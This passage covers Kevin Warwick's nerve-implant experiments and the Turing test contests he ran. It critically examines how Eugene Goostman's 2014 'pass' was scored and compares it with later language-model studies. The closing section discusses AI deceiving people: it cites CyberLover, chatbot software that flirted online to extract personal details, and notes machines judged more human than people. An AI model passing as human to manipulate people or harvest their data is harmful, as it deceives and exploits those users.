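In the second stage, on 14 March 2002, surgeons at the Radcliffe Infirmary in Oxford spent two hours implanting a microelectrode array in the median nerve of Warwick's left arm, just below the wrist. The array was a chip 4 mm square with 100 electrodes, each 1.5 mm long. The median nerve carries sensation from much of the hand and commands to some of its muscles, so the electrodes could pick up signals going both ways and add new ones. Wires ran under the skin to a connector on the forearm. The electronics could use only 25 electrodes at a time, though the nerve carries many times that number of signals.

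Mackenzie writes in *The Application of Implant Technology for Cybernetic Systems*, a student's summary of the main paper, that the equipment amplified the signals 5,000 times and filtered out frequencies below 250 or above 7,500 cycles a second. The recordings still picked up interference. Warwick (2007) recalled that his nerve signals suddenly started "shooting around all over the place" when a researcher standing nearby received a text message.

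Warwick, Gasson and colleagues (2003) reported the main results in *The application of implant technology for cybernetic systems*, published in the medical journal Archives of Neurology. Blindfolded, Warwick used the implant to make a prosthetic hand grip an object with suitable force. Sensors in the hand measured force and slip, and a computer turned the readings into pulses on his nerve. The harder the hand gripped, the more pulses he received, so he could tell when to stop. According to Mackenzie, Warwick needed 12 days of practice to achieve a normal grip.

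Warwick then repeated the experiment from Columbia University in New York, with the prosthetic hand still in Reading. This was a harder test than the transfer to Buffalo, because the signals had to cross the Atlantic in both directions while he was gripping, and delay can upset a feedback loop. He also drove an electric wheelchair by opening and closing his hand. Mackenzie writes that the controller stepped through the possible movements, and a nerve signal stopped it at the one Warwick wanted. The implant therefore only had to work as a single switch, which is still useful for someone who cannot move.

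The array stayed in for 96 days, until 18 June, and caused no infection and no loss of feeling or movement that Warwick could notice. Surgeons removed it because the connection through the skin was wearing out. Later tests found no measurable lasting harm. Warwick and colleagues also reported that his response to stimulation "improved considerably" during the trial, but their abstract doesn't quantify the improvement or give a success rate for any of the tasks. The project's leader was the only subject, so the trial showed that these things were possible for one healthy, highly motivated person, but not how safe or reliable they would be for patients.

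Warwick's hand also worked normally throughout. When he moved it, the array picked up the resulting signals in the nerve. A glove with sensors could have done as much for him without surgery. Recording from the nerve becomes worthwhile when the hand is missing, but an amputee cannot produce the sensory signals that come from moving a real hand. Success in a healthy volunteer was encouraging for amputees, but it did not test whether the method would work without those signals, which is harder.

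### The ultrasonic cap

The sensory experiment came closer to the enhancement Warwick had in mind. The team put ultrasonic sensors on a baseball cap and used their output to stimulate the nerve. There were no pulses when nothing was nearby, and the pulse rate rose in proportion as an object approached, up to a maximum at 30 cm. Warwick took several weeks to recognise the pulses reliably, but he then learned to use the cap in only five or six minutes. He could then walk blindfolded through a cluttered laboratory, though more slowly than usual, and did so in front of witnesses. In another test he kept a constant distance from a board that a researcher moved towards him.

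An observer could check these things, but it is less clear whether Warwick had gained a new sense. He said the pulses did not feel like touch, and that an object approaching quickly frightened him, but only he could know what the pulses felt like. They also reached his brain through a nerve that normally carries touch. In *An attempt to extend human sensory capabilities by means of implant technology*, Warwick, Gasson and colleagues (2005) were suitably cautious and called the experiment "a one off trial". Two years later, Warwick (2007) told an audience, "If anybody wants an ultrasonic sense, fine, we have the technology."

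Wendell Wallach, a bioethicist at Yale University, did not see why anyone would want it. He told The World (2013) that extra senses might distract people from the ones they have, as telephones distract drivers. This worry is reasonable for sighted people but applies much less to blind people, whom Warwick also had in mind. However, a blind person could get similar information from a vibrating device worn on the skin.

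### Three pulses and "telepathy"

For the most publicised experiment, Warwick's wife, Irena, had simpler electrodes implanted in her arm. When she moved her hand, equipment detected the nerve signals and sent them over the internet to stimulate his nerve. Defense One's *Actual Telepathy Is One Step Closer to the Battlefield* (2014) quoted a 2006 interview in which Warwick said he felt three pulses when she moved her hand three times. He called this the first "purely electronic communication from brain to brain" and "the basis for thought communication".

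In their scientific paper, *Thought communication and control*, Warwick, Gasson and colleagues (2004) claimed less. They described a link between two nervous systems as a first step towards thought communication, which would need implants in the brain or spinal cord. The paper's subtitle compares the method to radiotelegraphy, which is about right. The link carried a count of hand movements from one person to the other. The receiver could not tell from the pulses what the sender was thinking, unless they had agreed on a code beforehand.

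Later researchers made the same distinction. Giulio Ruffini, who worked on a brain-to-brain experiment, objected in Defense One that Warwick's signals had passed through the nerves of the arm, with the hand as an intermediary. Christopher James of the University of Southampton credited Warwick with person-to-person communication through the nervous system but claimed the first "true brain to brain interfacing" for his own work. Both men had an interest in making this distinction, but they were right, because a definition of brain-to-brain communication that included signals sent through arm nerves would also include a tap on the shoulder.

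Irena Warwick also wore jewellery that changed from blue to red when the computer detected signs of excitement in her husband's nerve. Warwick joked to his 2007 audience that she might see it turn red while he was elsewhere and wonder "who is he doing it with?" A scientific claim that the jewellery showed his excitement would need evidence that the signals came from excitement and not, for instance, a clenched fist.

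### "Captain Cyborg"

The Register, a technology news site, nicknamed Warwick "Captain Cyborg" and used the name for years. Some critics called his work "not very scientific" and closer to entertainment. That criticism is fair for the talk of telepathy, the jewellery and the robot suicide, but not for the 2002 implant as a whole, which involved real surgical risk, led to papers in refereed journals and tested whether a person could send and receive signals through a nerve at the same time.

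Admirers called Warwick "an extraordinarily creative experimenter", and the project also had a medical aim. On the trade site EXPO21XX, Reading traced the idea to Wiener, who had imagined "nervous prostheses" that would let people with spinal injuries control their paralysed limbs. In 2011 the Royal Society of Medicine gave Warwick a medal. Nobody regained a lost ability through Project Cyborg itself, so the medical defence is strongest as a claim about feasibility.

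Other groups have since done that for patients. *Restoration of motor control and proprioceptive and cutaneous sensation in humans* (2017) reported on amputees who each had two 100-electrode arrays, one in the median nerve and one in another arm nerve. They could control a virtual hand and feel sensations from the missing one. In *A Robust Neuromuscular Interface to Restore Lost Function in People with Amputations* (2025), Vaskov, Wallace and colleagues put the electrodes in small muscle grafts attached to the cut nerves, and got strong, stable control signals in all four patients. In *First-in-human implementation of a bidirectional somatosensory neuroprosthetic system with wireless communication* (2025), Cady, Lambrecht and colleagues used a wireless link for both movement and touch, which avoids the connection through the skin that ended Warwick's trial.

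Brain implants have gone further. The Next Web's *AI and a brain implant restored a paralysed man's movement and touch* (2026) reported that a system called the "double neural bypass" had given a man paralysed from the chest down the use and feeling of his hand, with gains lasting years. Such results support Warwick's belief that electronics can both send signals to the nervous system and receive them from it. But these implants restore abilities that most people already have, while his remedy for machine takeover depends on implants that make people more intelligent.

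## The Turing test events

From 2008, Warwick tested in public how well machines could pass for people in conversation. He organised three rounds of these Turing tests with Huma Shah, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject at Reading. After the third round, in June 2014, they announced that a program had passed.

### Turing's forecast

Alan Turing, the British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, proposed the test in a 1950 article in the journal Mind. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with an imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, both out of sight, and must decide which is which.

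Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play this game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. Many people have taken the corresponding error rate of 30% as the pass mark.

Turing did not call the 30% figure a pass mark. Bishop (2010) treats the sentence it comes from as a slightly ambiguous prediction. In *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (2015), Warwick and Shah admit that the sentence reads like a prediction, but they use the figure as the pass mark because Turing gave no others for the test. They also quote his later statement that a machine would pass only if it fooled "a considerable portion of a jury" of non-experts. So Turing did think of the test as something a machine could pass, but his later statement did not specify what proportion of the jury it had to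 fool.

A program that fools interrogators 30% of the time has done what Turing expected of computers by about 2000, but it is not indistinguishable from a person. If a machine imitated people perfectly, the interrogator could only guess, and would be wrong half the time. Interrogators who are wrong 30% of the time can still usually tell the machine from the human.

### How the organisers kept score

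In a parallel-paired test, the judge sees two conversations side by side on one screen and knows that one partner is human and the other a program. The judge can divide the five minutes between them freely, so each gets about two and a half on average. The judge then marks each partner as human, machine or unsure. The program scores a point unless the judge marks it as a machine, so "unsure" counts the same as "human". A judge can mark both partners as human despite knowing that one is a program. If 30 judges each question a program once and ten do not mark it as a machine, its score is 33%.

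Warwick and Shah themselves pointed out that a program can score under this rule without writing a word. In 2014 a technical fault apparently kept a program called Cleverbot silent for a whole conversation, and the judge marked it "unsure". Cleverbot's total was 7%, or two judges out of 30, so the fault probably accounted for half its score.

### Reading, 2008

The first round was the final of the 2008 Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest named after its sponsor, Hugh Loebner. Conversations in the previous four contests had lasted more than twenty minutes. Shah (2009) explained in *2008 Loebner Prize* that the organisers cut this to five minutes because they felt machines were not ready for longer tests, and because Turing had written "after five minutes". The first reason matters when judging the later claim that a machine passed, because it shows the organisers knew a five-minute test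 was easier.

More than a hundred people aged 8 to 64 tried out thirteen programs that summer and chose six for the final on 12 October. One dropped out because it could not be set up in time, according to IOL. Twelve judges questioned the other five. The winner, Elbot, fooled three of the twelve, or 25%, as Shah (2009) reported in *Winner of 2008 Loebner Prize for Artificial Intelligence*. Eugene Goostman, which came second, fooled one, a journalist from The Times. The hidden human in that test was not a native speaker of English. The journalist took her for the machine, and had the same trouble when she was paired with Elbot. A program's score therefore depends partly on the people it competes against.

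Scott Jensen, a judge in the summer round, commented under Shah's report that nobody could mistake any of the programs for a person. Jensen had told each web-based program, "My car is red", and asked what colour the car was. Only Eugene could still answer when Jensen asked again later. Shah replied that Jensen had questioned the programs one at a time and that the parallel form was harder for them. Jensen thought it was easier for them, because the judge has to follow two conversations at once.

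A sharper dispute followed with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had judged some of the tests with his students. *Turing's Imitation Game* (Floridi, Taddeo and Turilli, 2009) called the game an impossible challenge for all machines "and some judges". By Warwick and Shah's account, Floridi's team believed they had identified every partner correctly in their nine tests. *Hidden interlocutor misidentification in practical Turing Tests* (Shah and Warwick, 2010) replied that Floridi's team had been right in fewer than 56% of them, or five out of nine. This effectively answers anyone who feels sure of spotting a chatbot. It also makes the scores harder to interpret, because a careless judge raises a program's score just as a better program does.

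No program had reached 30%. In *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel-paired imitation game*, Shah and Warwick (2010) recalled that Turing had later spoken of "at least" a hundred years. Shah had been more hopeful in a comment soon after the contest, guessing that a program might reach 30% under the same rules in four or five years.

### Bletchley Park, 2012

The second round took place on 23 June 2012, a hundred years after Turing's birth, at Bletchley Park, where he had worked as a codebreaker. *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*, by Shah, Warwick and colleagues, describes 180 five-minute tests with 30 judges, 25 hidden humans and five programs. Half the tests were controls, in which the judge might face two humans or two machines. The rest compared the two forms that Shah and Jensen had argued about.

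Judges misidentified the machine in 8 of 60 parallel-paired tests (13%) and in 7 of 30 one-to-one tests (23%). The organisers concluded that the parallel form was harder for machines. They may well be right, but the evidence is weak. Two of the seven one-to-one errors were "unsure" marks, and the rate drops to 17% without them. With so few tests, chance could easily explain the whole difference. The transcripts also partly support Jensen, since judges who became interested in one conversation tended to neglect the other.

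Eugene did best, with 29.17% according to *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* (Shah, 2014). It is unclear which tests this figure covers. The 60 parallel-paired tests come to about 12 for each program, and no whole number of judges out of 12 gives 29.17%. The same page gives Eugene's 2008 score as 25%, which was actually Elbot's.

### The Royal Society, 2014

The third round used only the parallel-paired form. Over 6 and 7 June 2014, 30 judges held 150 tests of this kind at the Royal Society in London, with 30 hidden humans and the same five programs as in 2012. Each judge met each program once, for five minutes. The judges included computer scientists, students, journalists, a vet and a member of the House of Lords. John Barnden, a professor at the University of Birmingham, checked the scores. In *Can machines think?* (2015), Warwick and Shah gave these results:

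| Program | Judges who did not mark it as a machine | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Eugene Goostman | 10 of 30 | 33% |
| Elbot | 8 of 30 | 27% |
| JFred | 6 of 30 | 20% |
| Ultra Hal | 4 of 30 | 13% |
| Cleverbot | 2 of 30 | 7% |

Eugene poses as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine, who has a guinea pig and speaks imperfect English. In one of the ten successful conversations, Eugene passed on greetings from the guinea pig, Bill. The judge asked whether Bill was male or female, and Eugene replied, "Ask Bill personally, please." When she asked about the weather, Eugene wrote, "Let's get on with our conversation!" She marked Eugene "unsure". She marked the woman in the other window as a machine and gave her 20 out of 100 for humanlike conversation, possibly because of a joke about left hands.

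Eugene's main technique was to change the subject. Eugene asked all ten of these judges where they came from, using one of three stock wordings. Each judge met Eugene only once, so none could notice the repetition.

### The announcement and the objections

The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that a program, Eugene, had passed the test "for the very first time". It called Eugene a supercomputer, which the university later corrected to a computer program. It also stated that Eugene had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human, which does not match the organisers' own paper. Of the ten judges, six marked Eugene as human and four were unsure, so it convinced 20% of them.

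Warwick and Shah could fairly reply that Turing wrote of the "right identification", which an unsure judge has not made. They could even have claimed 43% by counting another three judges who identified Eugene but made a mistake about the human. But a result that can be 20%, 33% or 43%, depending on the rule, is a poor basis for announcing a historic milestone. The sample was also small. With ten successes in 30 tests, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 51%. One fewer success would have put Eugene on exactly 30%, which is a pass in one of the organisers' 2015 papers ("30% or more") and a fail in the other ("more than 30%").

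Critics objected most to the persona. The NESS (2014) argued that posing as a foreign 13-year-old makes the test easier to pass, because judges can excuse ignorance by his age and strange answers by his English. Eugene's main developer, Vladimir Veselov, had likewise said the age made it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". Warwick and Shah answered that any program needs a character to pass for a person, and that in most of the ten conversations Eugene never explained who it was supposed to be. The transcripts support the second point, but the persona did not need explaining to be effective. Four of the six judges who marked Eugene as human took it for a non-native speaker, and had evidently attributed its mistakes to its English.

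Critics also objected that the test was too short. Imperial College London reported in *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* that Murray Shanahan, a professor there, was among the experts who disputed the pass. He argued that Turing would have required much longer conversations for human-level AI. Warwick and Shah replied that five minutes was the only length Turing ever mentioned, but conceded that it would be extremely difficult for a program of the time to fool anyone for twenty. They are right about Turing's text, but their concession suggests that Eugene's success depended on the short time limit.

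The 33% score was not a record either. Shah (2016), in *The Turing test is more than mere theatre*, noted that a program had deceived half the judges at the first Loebner Prize in 1991, and that Cleverbot's developer claimed a score of 59.3% from 1,334 votes at an event in India in 2011. Warwick had anticipated this objection in the announcement, arguing that a true Turing test does not fix the topics beforehand and that his judges could ask anything. His argument excludes the 1991 result, because that contest restricted the questions. Cleverbot's result is harder to interpret. The same program, though perhaps not the same version, scored 59% in India and 7% in London, so such scores mean little apart from the conditions that produced them.

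### Language models take the test

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, have since run larger experiments with language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. They included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for comparison. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports a public online test. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each judge had five minutes with a single partner, human or machine. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) used the parallel form, again for five minutes, with two separate groups of participants. Jones and Bergen registered their plan in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing a favourable scoring rule afterwards.

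| Experiment | ELIZA judged human | Best language model judged human | Real people judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, public online test | 22% | 49.7% (GPT-4) | 66% |
| 2024, one partner | 22% | 54% (GPT-4) | 67% |
| 2025, human and machine together | 23% | 73% (GPT-4.5) | 27% (against GPT-4.5) |

In 2025 the judges had to say which of the two partners was human, so a perfect imitation would score 50%. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it over the real person nearly three times in four, which was significantly above 50%. LLaMa-3.1, given the same instructions, scored 56%, which was not significantly different from the humans. GPT-4o scored 21%.

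Eugene's 33% is not directly comparable with Jones and Bergen's results, but it can be roughly converted using the judges' marks that Warwick and Shah reported. Three of the 30 judges rated Eugene as more human than its partner, 20 rated the partner as more human, and seven gave both the same mark. If those seven had been forced to choose and had split evenly, Eugene would have won about 22% of the time, close to ELIZA's 23%. People may judge differently when they cannot answer "unsure", but the estimate still supports Jones and Bergen's claim that their result is the first evidence of a machine passing a standard three-party test.

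The persona objection also applies to GPT-4.5, which played a character too, but it is weaker there. An invented character can excuse some mistakes but hardly explains why judges would prefer the machine to a real person. The objection about length still applies, because these conversations were no longer than Eugene's.

### Fooling judges and intelligence

Warwick did not claim that Eugene's success brought a machine takeover closer. He and Shah wrote in 2015 that the Turing test "never was and never will be" a test of human-level intelligence, and that passing it shows only an ability to communicate. They overstated the history, since Turing had introduced an early imitation game in a 1948 paper about whether machinery could show intelligent behaviour. But their conclusion is consistent with the 2023 experiment, in which judges based their decisions mainly on linguistic style (35%) and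 social and emotional traits (27%).

The test also fits poorly with Warwick's own warning about machines that can outwit people, whose intelligence he allowed might be quite unlike the human kind. A machine that was brilliant at planning a war could fail the test because it didn't understand a joke, and Eugene could pass by Warwick's count without being able to plan anything.

Deception is the only ability the tests measure that would help a machine gain power over people. Warwick called the 2014 result a "wake-up call to cybercrime", and the danger already existed. *From the buzzing in Turing's head to machine intelligence contests* (Shah and Warwick, 2010) cited a report of CyberLover, software that flirted with people online to get them to reveal personal details. It served the aims of the criminals who ran it. A language model that people judge to be human more often than they do real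 people could do the same work far better, but its Turing test score doesn't show whether it has aims of its own.
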